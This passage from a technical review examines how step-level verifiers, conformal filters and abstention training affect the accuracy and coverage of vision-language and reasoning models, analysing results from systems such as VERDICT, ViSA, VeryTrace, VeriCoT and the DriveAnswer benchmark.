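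| VeriCoT | Each statement, as a logical formula | Premises taken from text or common sense | Logic solver and language model | No |

Only VeryTrace's planning tests use a structured world model. The other experiments are comparisons that show how step checking behaves with a different reference.

### Three judges looking at one image

In VERDICT, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes three candidates for the next line of its reasoning. The same model then gives each candidate three scores from 0 to 1, using a separate prompt for each score. The visual score measures whether the image shows what the line describes, the logical score measures whether the line follows from earlier ones, and the contextual score measures whether it stays relevant to the question.

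A plain average would hide disagreement between these judges, so Sinha and colleagues first pull the scores towards one another:

```
adjusted score  =  (average of the other two adjusted scores + λ × own score) / (1 + λ)
```

The score of a judge with a higher λ moves less. The visual judge has a λ of 1.5, the logical judge 1.0 and the contextual judge 0.8. This gives three linear equations, which have exactly one solution. The system accepts a candidate if its adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and lie, on average, less than 0.1 from their mean.

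Suppose a candidate's visual, logical and contextual scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean is 0.71 and their average distance from it is 0.11, so the system rejects the candidate. It would accept a candidate with three original scores of 0.7, although both candidates have the same original average.

VERDICT continues with the accepted candidate that has the highest mean. If it accepts none, which happens on about 15% of steps, it takes the candidate whose mean minus disagreement is highest, so it always produces an answer.

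Average accuracy over six visual reasoning benchmarks rose from 66.31% to 70.15%. The smallest gain was 1.62 points on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and the largest was 5.95 points on CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth and distance. Picking one of three candidates at random gave 66.87%, and picking the one with the highest plain average of the judges' scores gave 68.70%. The judges' scores account for more of the gain than the treatment of disagreement, which adds about 1.5 points.

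Five critics that other researchers had trained to judge reasoning all lowered average accuracy compared with the unchecked model, and one lowered accuracy on CV-Bench-3D by 22 points. Sinha and colleagues also compared VERDICT with five methods that generate several complete answers and then combine, revise or choose among them. Four of the five lowered average accuracy. This is not strong evidence for checking steps instead of answers, because a simple majority vote lost 6.9 points on AI2D, and voting rarely does that much harm. The way these methods were set up, or the program that extracted the answers, may explain part of the drop.

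VERDICT takes 3.8 times as long as the unchecked model when its calls run one after another. Writing three candidates takes 3.0 times as long as the unchecked model, and the nine short scoring calls add the other 0.8.

Checking can also lower accuracy if the judges are too weak. With judges of 2 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of three-dimensional spatial reasoning, was 0.44 points lower than without checking. Because all three judges are the same model, they can make the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure settles on a wrong verdict when all the judges are confidently wrong, but they did not measure how often this happens.

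### A window blind and a step stool

Sinha and colleagues report two cases in which the unchecked model was right and VERDICT was wrong. In the first, the task is to count the blinds on two windows. The unchecked model finds a white blind partly covering the left window and counts it. VERDICT checks both windows again, does not find enough confirmation of the partly visible blind, and answers zero.

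The second question compares the height of a notebook with that of a step stool. Neither version finds a stool in the image. The unchecked model reasons that a step stool stands on the floor, and so below a notebook at table height, which is the expected answer. VERDICT will not give the unseen stool a position and chooses the only object that has one. (The paper describes the stool as absent from the scene. Since the question has a correct answer, whoever wrote it may have seen a stool that both versions missed.)

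The prompts make both errors likely. The visual prompt calls for a low score when a line makes a definite claim about something obscured or cropped out, and the blind is half hidden. The logical prompt calls for a lower score when a step needs an outside fact, such as where people keep step stools. A verifier with a written record would be prone to the same errors if the record omitted the blind or if no rule supplied the missing fact.

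Nobody can tell from the paper how often VERDICT turns right answers wrong. It gives only the net change, which is positive on all six benchmarks, so the system repaired more answers than it spoiled. One ablation does give a minimum for the harm done by rejection:

| Benchmark | Full VERDICT | Ranking without rejection | Random choice among accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench-2D | 79.22% | 78.14% | 77.05% |
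| CV-Bench-3D | 82.34% | 82.08% | 80.42% |
| 3DSRBench | 59.02% | 60.31% | 57.84% |
| AI2D | 83.14% | 82.17% | 82.55% |

On 3DSRBench, the system was more accurate when it ranked all three candidates without rejecting any. Compared with ranking alone, rejection must therefore have changed at least 1.3% of the answers (about 36 of 2,772) from right to wrong, and more if it also corrected some. On the other three benchmarks, rejection raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

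Of the candidate steps that VERDICT rejected, 48.1% on 3DSRBench and 72.9% on CV-Bench-3D belonged to chains that ended in a correct answer. These figures are not false rejection rates. A rejected step is usually not part of the finished chain, so the "correct" label seems to describe an answer that the system reached through other steps. The published shares support this reading, because they add up to 59.0% correct on 3DSRBench, which is VERDICT's accuracy. Under this labelling, the window blind case would count in favour of rejection because its chain ended in a wrong answer.

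These figures show that disagreement is a weak warning sign. A step from a chain that ended wrongly has higher disagreement than a step from a chain that ended correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Lowering VERDICT's threshold for the mean score almost to zero reportedly raised accuracy on 3DSRBench from 59.0% to 68.7%, but such a large gain is doubtful. When any candidate passes the usual threshold, both settings lead to the same choice because VERDICT picks the candidate with the highest mean. The settings can differ only on steps where every candidate fails the usual threshold, which are about 12% of steps on this benchmark. VERDICT correctly answered 47.8% of the questions containing such a step. Even if a fifth of all questions contained one, the lower threshold would have to correct more than 90% of VERDICT's errors on those questions to raise overall accuracy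 by 9.7 points.

### Claims about views that no camera took

Some questions are hard to answer from a single photograph, such as whether an object would be on the left after a person walked forward and turned. MindJourney, an earlier system, uses a video generator (a "world model" in the other sense of the term) to produce the views a camera would capture after such moves. A vision-language model scores these views for helpfulness, and the answering model receives the highest-scoring ones along with the photograph.

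Jha and colleagues found little value in the helpfulness score. On 50 questions, the answering model was more certain when given randomly chosen views than when given views chosen by the score. They describe this as better calibration, but certainty is useful only if the more certain answers are more often right. More tellingly, the model became less sure of its wrong answers as the number of random views grew, while the scored views had no consistent effect. MindJourney also favoured left turns, which made up 46–53% of the moves it selected.

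ViSA replaces the single score with small claims that a model can check. One prompt shows the photograph and an imagined view, and asks for two to four specific changes that would help decide between the possible answers, such as "the chair moves closer to the left edge". A second prompt presents each claim with the same two pictures. The model labels the claim entailed, contradicted or insufficient, and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. The view's score is then:

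```
evidence quality  =  share of claims entailed  ×  average confidence over all claims
```

A view's score is the fraction of its claims that are entailed, multiplied by the average confidence of the verdicts. If three of four claims are entailed and the average confidence is 0.8, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The average includes every verdict, so greater confidence that a claim is false raises the score. Averaging confidence over only the entailed claims would avoid this.

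A high score means the claims describe the imagined view correctly, so if the generator adds a chair that isn't in the room, a claim about that chair still passes. ViSA also checks only the evidence that goes to the answering model, not that model's later reasoning.

The table gives accuracy on SAT-Real, a set of 150 questions about real photographs. All versions used the vision-language model InternVL3-14B, which scored 41.3% with no imagined views.

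| How the system chose views | 1 view | 2 views | 3 views | 4 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| Helpfulness score (MindJourney) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Checked claims (ViSA) | 65.3% | 68.7% | 69.3% | 72.7% |

Most of the improvement came from having any imagined views, since random ones added at least 22 points. Part of that gain may reflect a problem with the baseline. The model scored 41.3% without imagined views, but Jha and colleagues describe the questions as having two choices, so guessing should score about 50%.

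With four views, ViSA's lead over MindJourney grew to eight percentage points, or 12 of the 150 questions. Five of those 12 came from the 23 questions about how the camera had moved, of which ViSA answered 96% correctly. Jha and colleagues suggest that imagined views give especially direct evidence about camera movement, and that ViSA corrects MindJourney's bias in choosing moves. Scoring each view separately may also help, because MindJourney scores all the views together and tends to give similar ones nearly the same score.

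The advantage was less clear when the generator simulated two moves in a row. ViSA averaged 68.0% over the four settings, compared with 66.8% for MindJourney and 61.7% for random choice. With four views, random choice scored higher than both.

On MMSI-Bench, a harder benchmark with four choices per question, none of the methods improved steadily with more views. Jha and colleagues used 162 of its questions, on which the model scored 27.2% without imagined views. ViSA scored 35.8% with one view, the best result of any method, but 25.9% with two and 32.7% with three. Across all six combinations of views and moves, the averages were 30.8% for ViSA, 31.5% for MindJourney and 31.2% for random choice. With so few questions, a score near 33% has a margin of error of about seven points, so much of the variation could be chance.

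The proposed explanation is that the imagined views lack the necessary information. MMSI-Bench questions depend on details such as exact alignment, texture and colour, which the video generator blurs or changes, and choosing among views can't restore a detail missing from all of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The only evidence is a lower picture-quality score on MMSI-Bench (4.53 against 5.12) from a program that predicts how attractive people find an image, and an attractive image can still show a chair in the wrong place. Comparing the imagined views with real photographs from the same positions would be a better test.

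### Turning text into a state that code can check

VeryTrace comes closest to the systems in the earlier sections, because it keeps a written state and updates it at each step. A language model first reads only the problem and lists the starting facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It then translates the written reasoning into typed steps. A step can compute a value, adopt an assumption, make a deduction or state the conclusion. A robot's plan on a grid might become (a made-up example):

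```
initial state:    position = (3, 4), facing east
constraint:       position is never (5, 4), which holds an obstacle
step 1, compute:  move forward, position = (4, 4)
step 2, compute:  move forward, position = (5, 4)    violates the constraint
```

Ordinary code checks that each step has the required fields and refers only to earlier steps. It also recalculates values and tests any constraint that the translation has expressed as a formula. A language model judges the deductions, the assumptions, the constraints still stated in words, and whether the conclusion follows. When a check fails, the model that wrote the reasoning receives the step number and the reason, and revises its reasoning. After five failed rounds, the system releases the last revision without checking it.

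The share of checking done by code depends on the task. Code checked about 81% of the computations on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but about 3% in CLUTRR, where the model works out family relationships from short stories.

Zhong and colleagues tested three models, but Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking always did the translating and judging. The table shows the results when it also did the original reasoning, so the effect of the check isn't mixed with help from a stronger model. Planning success means the plan worked when the researchers ran it in a simulated grid, so it is measured against the simulator's true state, not the record. Chain-of-Verification is an older method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft.

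| Test | No check | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace, model does all judging | VeryTrace, code and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Grid planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| CLUTRR | 36.0% | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The planning result is the best evidence here that checking steps against an explicit state produces more correct answers. The gain was 29 points over 300 trials, far more than chance would produce, while Chain-of-Verification gained only about 10 points. On AIME, the gain was two problems out of 30. On CLUTRR, Chain-of-Verification did just as well, so the formal state seems to have added nothing.

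The code contributed less to the gain than the system's design suggests. When Zhong and colleagues had the language model do the code's computation and constraint checks instead, planning success was only 3.7 points lower than with the full system in the same experiment. It fell by 7 points on medium grids and 5 on large ones, but rose by 1 point on small grids. Most of the gain must therefore come from writing out the state, the language model's judgements or the chance to revise. As with InfoCoordiBridge, a control in which the model revises without receiving a verdict would help separate these effects.

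The state can also be wrong. If the translation omits an obstacle, the code will accept a plan that runs into it. Zhong and colleagues hide the reasoning from the model during the first stage so that the model cannot omit a constraint that the reasoning violates. Merging the two stages lowered planning success from 94.7% to 88.4% on small grids. However, under the published prompt for the second stage, the model adds any further assumptions it finds in the reasoning, so a false assumption can still enter the record.

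In a separate test on school mathematics, the verifier passed 9.7% of wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of right ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and half of its wrongly rejected answers are still right after revision, then under the break-even condition it must correct 57% of the errors the verifier catches to avoid losing accuracy.

### Proving that a step follows

VeriCoT translates each reasoning step into first-order logic and checks it with Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas are consistent. In one example, a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. One step in the model's reasoning is "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023".

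The solver first tests whether what is already established contradicts the step, and then whether it implies the step. Here it does neither, because nothing so far connects birth years with ages. A language model therefore proposes the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The step then follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. If no acceptable premise is enough to make the step follow, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded. It has separate labels for contradictions and for sentences it cannot translate.

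Feng and colleagues start from the premise that Charlie is at most 18. The claim "Charlie is at most 15" would then be ungrounded, not a contradiction as they write, because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The difference matters for repair, since a contradicted claim is false if the premises are true, while an ungrounded one may only need more evidence.

The solver is exact, but a language model translates the sentences into formulas, supplies the premises and, in an optional check, judges whether the premises are acceptable. A proof therefore shows that the formulas follow from the premises. Feng and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee that the original sentences or the premises are correct.

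The VeriCoT paper reports tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Answers correct | Chains that pass | Correct among passing | Right answers that fail | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 44% | 11% |
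| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 74% | 21% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 83% | 10% |

Passing verification is good evidence that an answer is right on the logic puzzles but weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where 26% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones pass. A system that released only verified answers would withhold 55% to 85% of its answers. The verifier is not always mistaken when it fails a right answer, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

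When a chain failed, the model received the errors and revised its reasoning once.

| Test | Chains that pass, before | After revision | Answers correct, before | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 33.4% | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 25.2% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Many more chains passed, but the answers barely changed. InfoCoordiBridge's loop similarly improved agreement with its record more than correctness. On ProofWriter, 78% of the chains that passed only after revision had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed at the first attempt, so passing also became a less reliable sign of correctness. Some revisions evidently made the reasoning easier to prove without correcting the answer.

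VeriCoT's verdicts were more useful for choosing training examples. Feng and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning written by Claude. Training on randomly chosen examples left its accuracy on ProofWriter at about 47%, while training on examples that had passed VeriCoT's check raised it to 51.1%. On BioASQ, accuracy was 79.7% with the verified examples and 78.5% with the random ones. Discarding sound reasoning does little harm in training, because Claude can write another example, but a user whose correct answer fails the check gets no answer.

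## What refusing unsupported answers costs

Most verifiers can produce a score as well as a verdict, and someone must set the minimum score for releasing an answer. Most measurements of the drawbacks of that choice come from verifiers that use the image itself, not a structured world model. When studies do include a structured world model, researchers have mainly used it to write questions and mark answers.

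### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows coverage and risk at every possible threshold. Risk is the share of accepted claims that are false (100% minus selective accuracy). To draw the curve, researchers score a set of claims they already know to be true or false, sort them by score and accept them one at a time from the top, noting coverage and risk at each point. With a good score, the first claims accepted are nearly all true and risk rises as the threshold falls, whereas a useless score gives about the same risk at every threshold.

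Xu and colleagues plotted the share of claims a model could assert against risk, using 1,440 claims that a certain object appears in a photograph. Half of the claims were true according to human annotations. Their verifier checked each claim against the photograph's pixels by comparing the probability LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the claim when shown the photograph with the probability it gave when shown a blank image. The model could assert 18% of the claims at a risk of 5%, and 40% at a risk of 20%. The counts below are calculated from these figures.

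| Risk (share of asserted claims that are false) | Coverage | True claims asserted, of 720 | False claims asserted, of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 246 | 13 |
| 20% | 40% | 461 | 115 |
| 50% (no filter) | 100% | 720 | 720 |

With the risk limit set at 5%, the verifier withholds 82% of claims. A perfect verifier would withhold only the half that are false, but this one also withholds 474 true claims, about two-thirds of all the true ones. Raising the limit to 20% recovers 215 true claims and lets through 102 more false ones. Nearly a third of the additional claims are false, compared with 20% of all accepted claims.

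### From a curve to a guarantee

A threshold read off this curve may do worse on new claims, partly because some thresholds look good by luck. Conformal calibration is a family of statistical methods that set a threshold with a guarantee for claims the system has not yet seen. Xu and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance (17 in their main test).
2. For each one, count how many labelled calibration claims pass and how many of those are false.
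3. From the two counts, calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. If none qualifies, withhold everything.

Suppose 100 calibration claims pass a threshold and 3 of them are false. The observed error rate is 3%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 6.6%. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. With 17 thresholds, each bound is therefore allowed only a seventeenth of the permitted 10% chance of failure. This raises the upper bound to about 10.4%, so the threshold would narrowly miss a 10% target. If 1,000 claims passed and 30 were false, the bound would be below 5%.

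The guarantee holds with 90% probability over the choice of calibration claims, and only if new claims come from the same source as those claims. For example, calibrating on daytime photographs gives no guarantee for photographs taken at night. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across all claims, so one kind of claim can have a much higher error rate than the target.

On a larger set of 3,000 claims, half of them used for calibration, the guaranteed coverage was 14% at a 5% target, 23% at 10% and 28% at 20%. When fewer labelled claims are available, the model must withhold more of its claims to meet the guarantee. With only 500 claims from another benchmark, the same model could assert nothing at the 10% target, although its score separated true claims from false ones about as well.

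How much is withheld also depends on the model that writes the claims and on the scoring method. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which presents an earlier conformal filter, reports that the filter removed far fewer claims from GPT-4o-mini's answers than from other models' answers because more of its claims were true. In *IntroConformal* (2026), scores taken from the answering model led to fewer abstentions than scores from external verifiers, with the same guarantee.

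### How much a second look recovers

For borderline claims, Xu and colleagues' system also scores five overlapping crops of the photograph and keeps the highest score. For example, the claim "there is a kite" scored 0.08 on the whole photograph, too low to assert, and 1.30 on a crop that zoomed in on the kite.

Keeping the highest of several scores can only raise a claim's score, even when the claim is false. When the researchers looked again but kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data. Calibrating the threshold on the scores from looking again corrects the problem. In the kite experiment, doing so raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49, and the kite still scored well above it.

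| Target risk | Coverage with one look | Coverage with a second look at borderline claims | Coverage with the old threshold (target missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 42% | 80% |

The second look helps at 10% and 20% but not at 5%. The procedure for a second look also requires choosing which scores count as borderline, so it tests 119 combinations instead of 17 thresholds and must apply a stricter bound to each. Under an equally strict bound, a single look covered only 4%.

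The second look took about two extra model runs per claim. Examining all five crops for every claim took five extra runs and covered less (22%) at the 10% target, because it also raised the scores of more false claims.

Xu and colleagues then tested claims that LLaVA-1.5 made in its own descriptions of 1,563 photographs, taking one claim from each description. Of these, 20.6% were false. With a target hallucination rate of 10%, the share of claims the system could assert rose from 24% with one look to 34% with two. Guaranteeing about half the original hallucination rate therefore meant withholding two-thirds of the claims, although about four-fifths of all the claims were true. With a 5% target, the system could not assert any claims, even with a second look.

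With a blank image, the score barely distinguishes true from false claims about left and right, because blanking lowers the probability of "the ball is left of the person" and "the ball is right of the person" by about the same amount. Xu and colleagues mirrored the image instead, which makes a true left-or-right claim false. A true claim then outscored a false one 77% of the time, compared with 57% for the blank image. Turning the image upside down did not work for "above" and "below", and they found no useful intervention for counts, colours or relative sizes, so the filter withholds all such claims. A scene record with coordinates could settle left and right by comparing two numbers, provided the coordinates are correct.

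### A gate in front of the model, or a model that declines

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies a more basic failure, in which a model answers a question about an image it never received. When asked where the colon is most prominent in a completely black image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed it in the upper right quadrant. The researchers compare two remedies that work from pixels without a scene record.

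The gate determines whether the model may answer. The method first retrains the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than four others. A small classifier then uses the match scores to reject unsuitable images, with a threshold set to keep 95% of valid ones.

Their trained model has no gate. It starts from the same retrained projector, and the researchers then train a small set of weights added to the language model. Each training question appears four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model is trained to give the correct answer when the question has its own image and to refuse in the other three cases.

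The table shows results on 1,028 questions from MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark that neither version saw in training. An answer counts as unsupported if it treats a blank or wrong image as the right one. A language model judges this using a caption of the image actually shown.

| Measure | Original model | With gate | Trained to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers to blank or wrong images | 38.0% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
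| Coverage of valid questions | 99.3% | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| Raw accuracy on valid questions | 56.3% | 42.1% | 56.7% |

Accuracy fell by 14 points, mostly because the projector was retrained. With the retrained projector and no gate, accuracy was already down 11 points, to 45.1%. The gate then rejected 94 of the 1,028 valid images, which removed about 31 right answers and lowered accuracy by another 3 points.

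A gate in front of the unmodified model is a fairer comparison, and Ahmed and colleagues tested several on their own development set. One gate, which used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, let through unsupported answers on 6.0% of invalid images, the same rate as the trained model. It declined slightly fewer valid questions (25.8% against 29.2%), but with it the model answered only 38.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the trained model and 55.2% for the original model without a gate. Unlike a gate, training can also improve the answers. Fine-tuning on valid images alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2% under slightly different scoring.

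Training a model to decline unsupported answers can also make it decline valid questions, and how many is hard to predict. Four runs that differed only in their random seed declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions on the main test. The two most cautious runs gave unsupported answers to about 6% of invalid images and answered about 46% of valid questions correctly. The other two gave unsupported answers to 12–14% of invalid images and answered about 52% of valid questions correctly, compared with 47% for the original model. Random variation in training had moved the model along something like a risk-coverage curve, where declining fewer questions meant giving more unsupported answers.

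The MMStar test used one of the less cautious runs, so it may understate the usual downside of refusing. After one run, the researchers made the first word of a refusal less probable, which cut that run's refusals of valid questions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from about 6% to 10.3%.

### Which version lost accuracy on HallusionBench

Ahmed and colleagues also tested both versions on the 1,129 yes-or-no questions of HallusionBench. They marked the answers with both a simple program that looks for "yes" or "no" and the benchmark's official GPT-4 grader.

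| Marking method | Original model | With gate | Trained to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 69.4% | 60.1% | 65.7% |
| Official grader | 56.2% | 48.2% | 56.7% |

The trained model lost 3.6 points (before rounding) when scored with the simple program, but scoring with the official grader did not confirm this loss. The gated version lost about 9 points by one scoring method and 8 by the other.

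Refusals explain little of the trained model's loss, since it declined only 4% of the questions that came with an image. Training seems to have made it answer "yes" too often. "Yes" was correct for 43% of image questions, but the models trained to decline gave that answer to 55–67% of them, compared with 30% for the original model. Refusals raised the overall score, because the benchmark counts a refusal as correct on its 178 questions without an image, and the trained model declined 45% of those. On image questions alone, the simple program recorded a drop of about 5 points.

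The gate's rejections were fairly well targeted. The underlying model was wrong on 67% of the image questions the gate rejected and 39% of those it accepted. Raw accuracy still fell from 62.2% to 60.1%, as the filtering formula predicts whenever some rejected answers are right.

### Driving questions with evidence removed

On the road, a camera may show the right pedestrian but not enough to answer the question, a case that is harder to define than a wrong or black image. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* presents DriveAnswer, a benchmark for this problem. It uses an explicit record to set the questions but gives the tested models only camera images.

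The record is a graph of verified objects, attributes and relations, drawn from the annotations, maps and object tracks of the driving dataset nuScenes. The researchers pick a fact from the graph, write a question that it answers, and list the evidence needed to answer it. For a question about whether a pedestrian is walking, this might be the pedestrian in several successive frames. One version of the question includes all the necessary images and should be answered. The other leaves out at least one necessary piece of evidence, so the correct response is to abstain. For example, a single frame would still show the pedestrian but not the movement.

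The fact stays true in both versions, so the graph alone cannot determine the right response. A verifier with the complete graph would accept the answer "walking" even when the model had only guessed it from one frame. The researchers separately label whether the supplied images support each piece of evidence, and people review doubtful cases.

The table gives results for five models on 2,830 pairs of questions, without special training.

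| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Abstained despite enough evidence | Answered without enough evidence | Right response to both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 6.5% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 11.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 13.2% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 17.4% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 6.6% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

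Molmo2-ER abstained too often when it had enough visual evidence, yet it answered most of the questions it should have declined. Raising or lowering its abstention threshold would fix only one of these faults. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% correctly when it had enough evidence, but it gave the right response to both the version with enough evidence and the version without it in only 1.1% of pairs. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports similar errors on spatial questions. No model both abstained on more than 55% of the questions that an obstruction made unanswerable and was right in more than 55% of its abstentions.

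Training on the paired questions improved both accuracy and refusal. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on questions with enough evidence rose from 67.3% to 81.5%, and its rate of answering questions without enough evidence fell from 30.4% to 0.4%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 84.2% and unsupported answering fell from 50.7% to 1.7%. Better refusal did not reduce accuracy here because the models learned the answers and the refusals together.

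These gains may not hold when evidence is missing in other ways. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B responded correctly to both versions of 82.9% of questions but correctly located all the relevant objects in only 43.2%. A model could learn to recognise the reduced version by some other sign, such as fewer images, without judging what the images show. The researchers audited the benchmark for shortcuts, but a test that removes evidence by a different method would be more convincing.

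### When a missing fact makes no difference

A system with an explicit record can sometimes avoid refusing by working out whether the missing fact matters. In the street scene, the record leaves open whether the vehicle is a van or an SUV. The system can still answer "Is there a vehicle ahead?" because the answer is yes in both cases, but it can't answer "Is there a van ahead?" without the missing fact.

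Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) build a system on this principle in *WINE*. It receives the structure of the scene and a small program that represents the question. Small models read object attributes from the image, and any attribute they have not read keeps all its possible values. If every remaining possibility leads to the same answer, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it reads more attributes or passes the question to a larger vision-language model.

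GQA is a set of questions about everyday photographs. On the GQA questions its programs could handle, the system reached 78.3% accuracy with 55.5% fewer calls to the 8-billion-parameter model than sending it every question. The system also beat two confidence-based gates when all three used the larger model equally often. The answers it gives without calling the larger model are reliable only if the scene structure and the program are correct and the true value is among the possibilities.

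### Helpful answers and true answers

Refusal is an extreme case of giving less information. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) uses PROVE, a benchmark that relies on an explicit record, to measure how much information models give and how much of it is true.

The researchers convert detailed human descriptions of photographs, averaging 136 words each, into scene graphs. GPT-4o then writes question-answer pairs, each with a short program. For "How many puppies are in the image?", the program finds the puppy entry in the graph and returns its count. The researchers discard the question if the program fails or returns a different answer from GPT-4o's. After further filtering, 10,600 questions remain.

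The programs check the questions. To mark a model's response, the researchers use a language model to split it into small facts and then compare these with the reference answer and the graph:

```
helpfulness   =  facts in the reference answer that the response contains
                 / all facts in the reference answer

truthfulness  =  facts in the response that the graph or the image supports
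                 / all facts in the response
```

Facts already stated in the question do not count towards helpfulness. If the reference answer is "four" and a model replies "There are four labradoodle puppies", the response is fully helpful. It is also fully truthful if the graph lists the breed, although a judge with only a brief caption might mark "labradoodle" as made up.

Prabhu and colleagues' results for twelve models give little support for the trade-off they describe, in which more helpful models hallucinate more. The correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness is about +0.1, whereas a trade-off would make it clearly negative. Without Qwen2-VL-2B, which scores badly on both measures, the correlation would be about −0.25, still weak for eleven models. GPT-4o was the most helpful (57.9%) and had above-average truthfulness (85.7%). Comparing it with LLaVA-1.5-7B does fit the trade-off,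 since the older model was less helpful (50.5%) but slightly more truthful (87.3%). The gap in truthfulness was larger on requests for descriptions, where GPT-4o had more room to add details.

The truthfulness score is too rough to separate the twelve models reliably, since they all lie between 82.2% and 87.3%. The score overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because the model that checks claims against the image accepts too many false ones. Using only the scene graph, without the image check, underestimated truthfulness by 15%, because even a graph made from a long human description leaves out many true details.

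### An UNKNOWN option in medicine

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions rather than on scenes. The models judged each answer option separately, as TRUE or FALSE in one run and as TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN in a second. They could use only a written line of reasoning derived from a medical knowledge graph, so they checked each option against an explicit text, though the text was about medicine in general and not a particular patient.

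| GPT-5.5's choices | Wrong verdicts, share of all | Coverage | Raw accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE or FALSE | 4.4% | 100% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN | 3.9% | 96.8% | 92.9% | 96.0% |

The UNKNOWN option prevented few errors and eliminated many correct verdicts. If the other verdicts stayed the same, about 108 of the 128 UNKNOWN verdicts replaced correct ones and only 20 replaced wrong ones. The option would be worthwhile only if a wrong verdict did more than five times as much harm as a right one did good, which may well be true in medicine. DeepSeek-R1 showed nearly the same pattern, with raw accuracy falling from 93.7% to 90.6%.

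Ranjan and colleagues also fetched more evidence when the model answered UNKNOWN, much as Xu and colleagues look again at a photograph. In this experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote its own reasoning and used it to judge the options. Whenever it marked an option UNKNOWN, the system looked that option up in SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms, and the model judged all the question's options again. Coverage rose from 97.6% to 99.5%, and raw accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

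The definitions probably explain only part of the gain. The second round corrected 64 of the 95 UNKNOWN verdicts, which accounts for 1.6 of the 4.2 points. The rest must have come from options the model had already marked TRUE or FALSE, for which the system looked nothing up. According to the main text, the model still judged each option alone in the second round, but the published prompt lists all the options and states that exactly one is true. With that information alone, the model could correct many verdicts. In a trial with 100 questions, a second round without definitions corrected just one verdict. This suggests that the definitions mattered, but only if the model could also compare the options in that trial.

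## Plans checked before they are carried out

In the refusal experiments, someone had to decide whether each answer was true. A simulator can test a plan more directly by carrying it out and checking whether the task succeeds, as in VeryTrace's grid experiments.

### A bowl in a closed cupboard

Planning systems describe each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold beforehand) and its effects (the facts it changes). To grasp a bowl, for example, a robot must be near it and have an empty hand, and any container around the bowl must be open. The effect is that the robot is holding the bowl.

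Suppose the record lists a bowl inside a closed cupboard, and the instruction is to put the bowl on the table. A language model might write this plan:

```
1. go to bowl             fails: the bowl is behind a closed door
2. grasp bowl
3. go to table
4. place bowl on table
```

Every object in the plan exists, so looking up names would reveal nothing wrong. The verifier has to simulate the plan instead, checking each action's preconditions against the record and then updating the record with its effects. A version that passes is longer:

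```
1. go to cupboard
2. open cupboard          effect: the cupboard is open
3. go to bowl
4. grasp bowl             effect: the robot holds the bowl
5. go to table
6. place bowl on table    effect: the bowl is on the table
7. go to cupboard
8. close cupboard
```

### From returning a plan to repairing it

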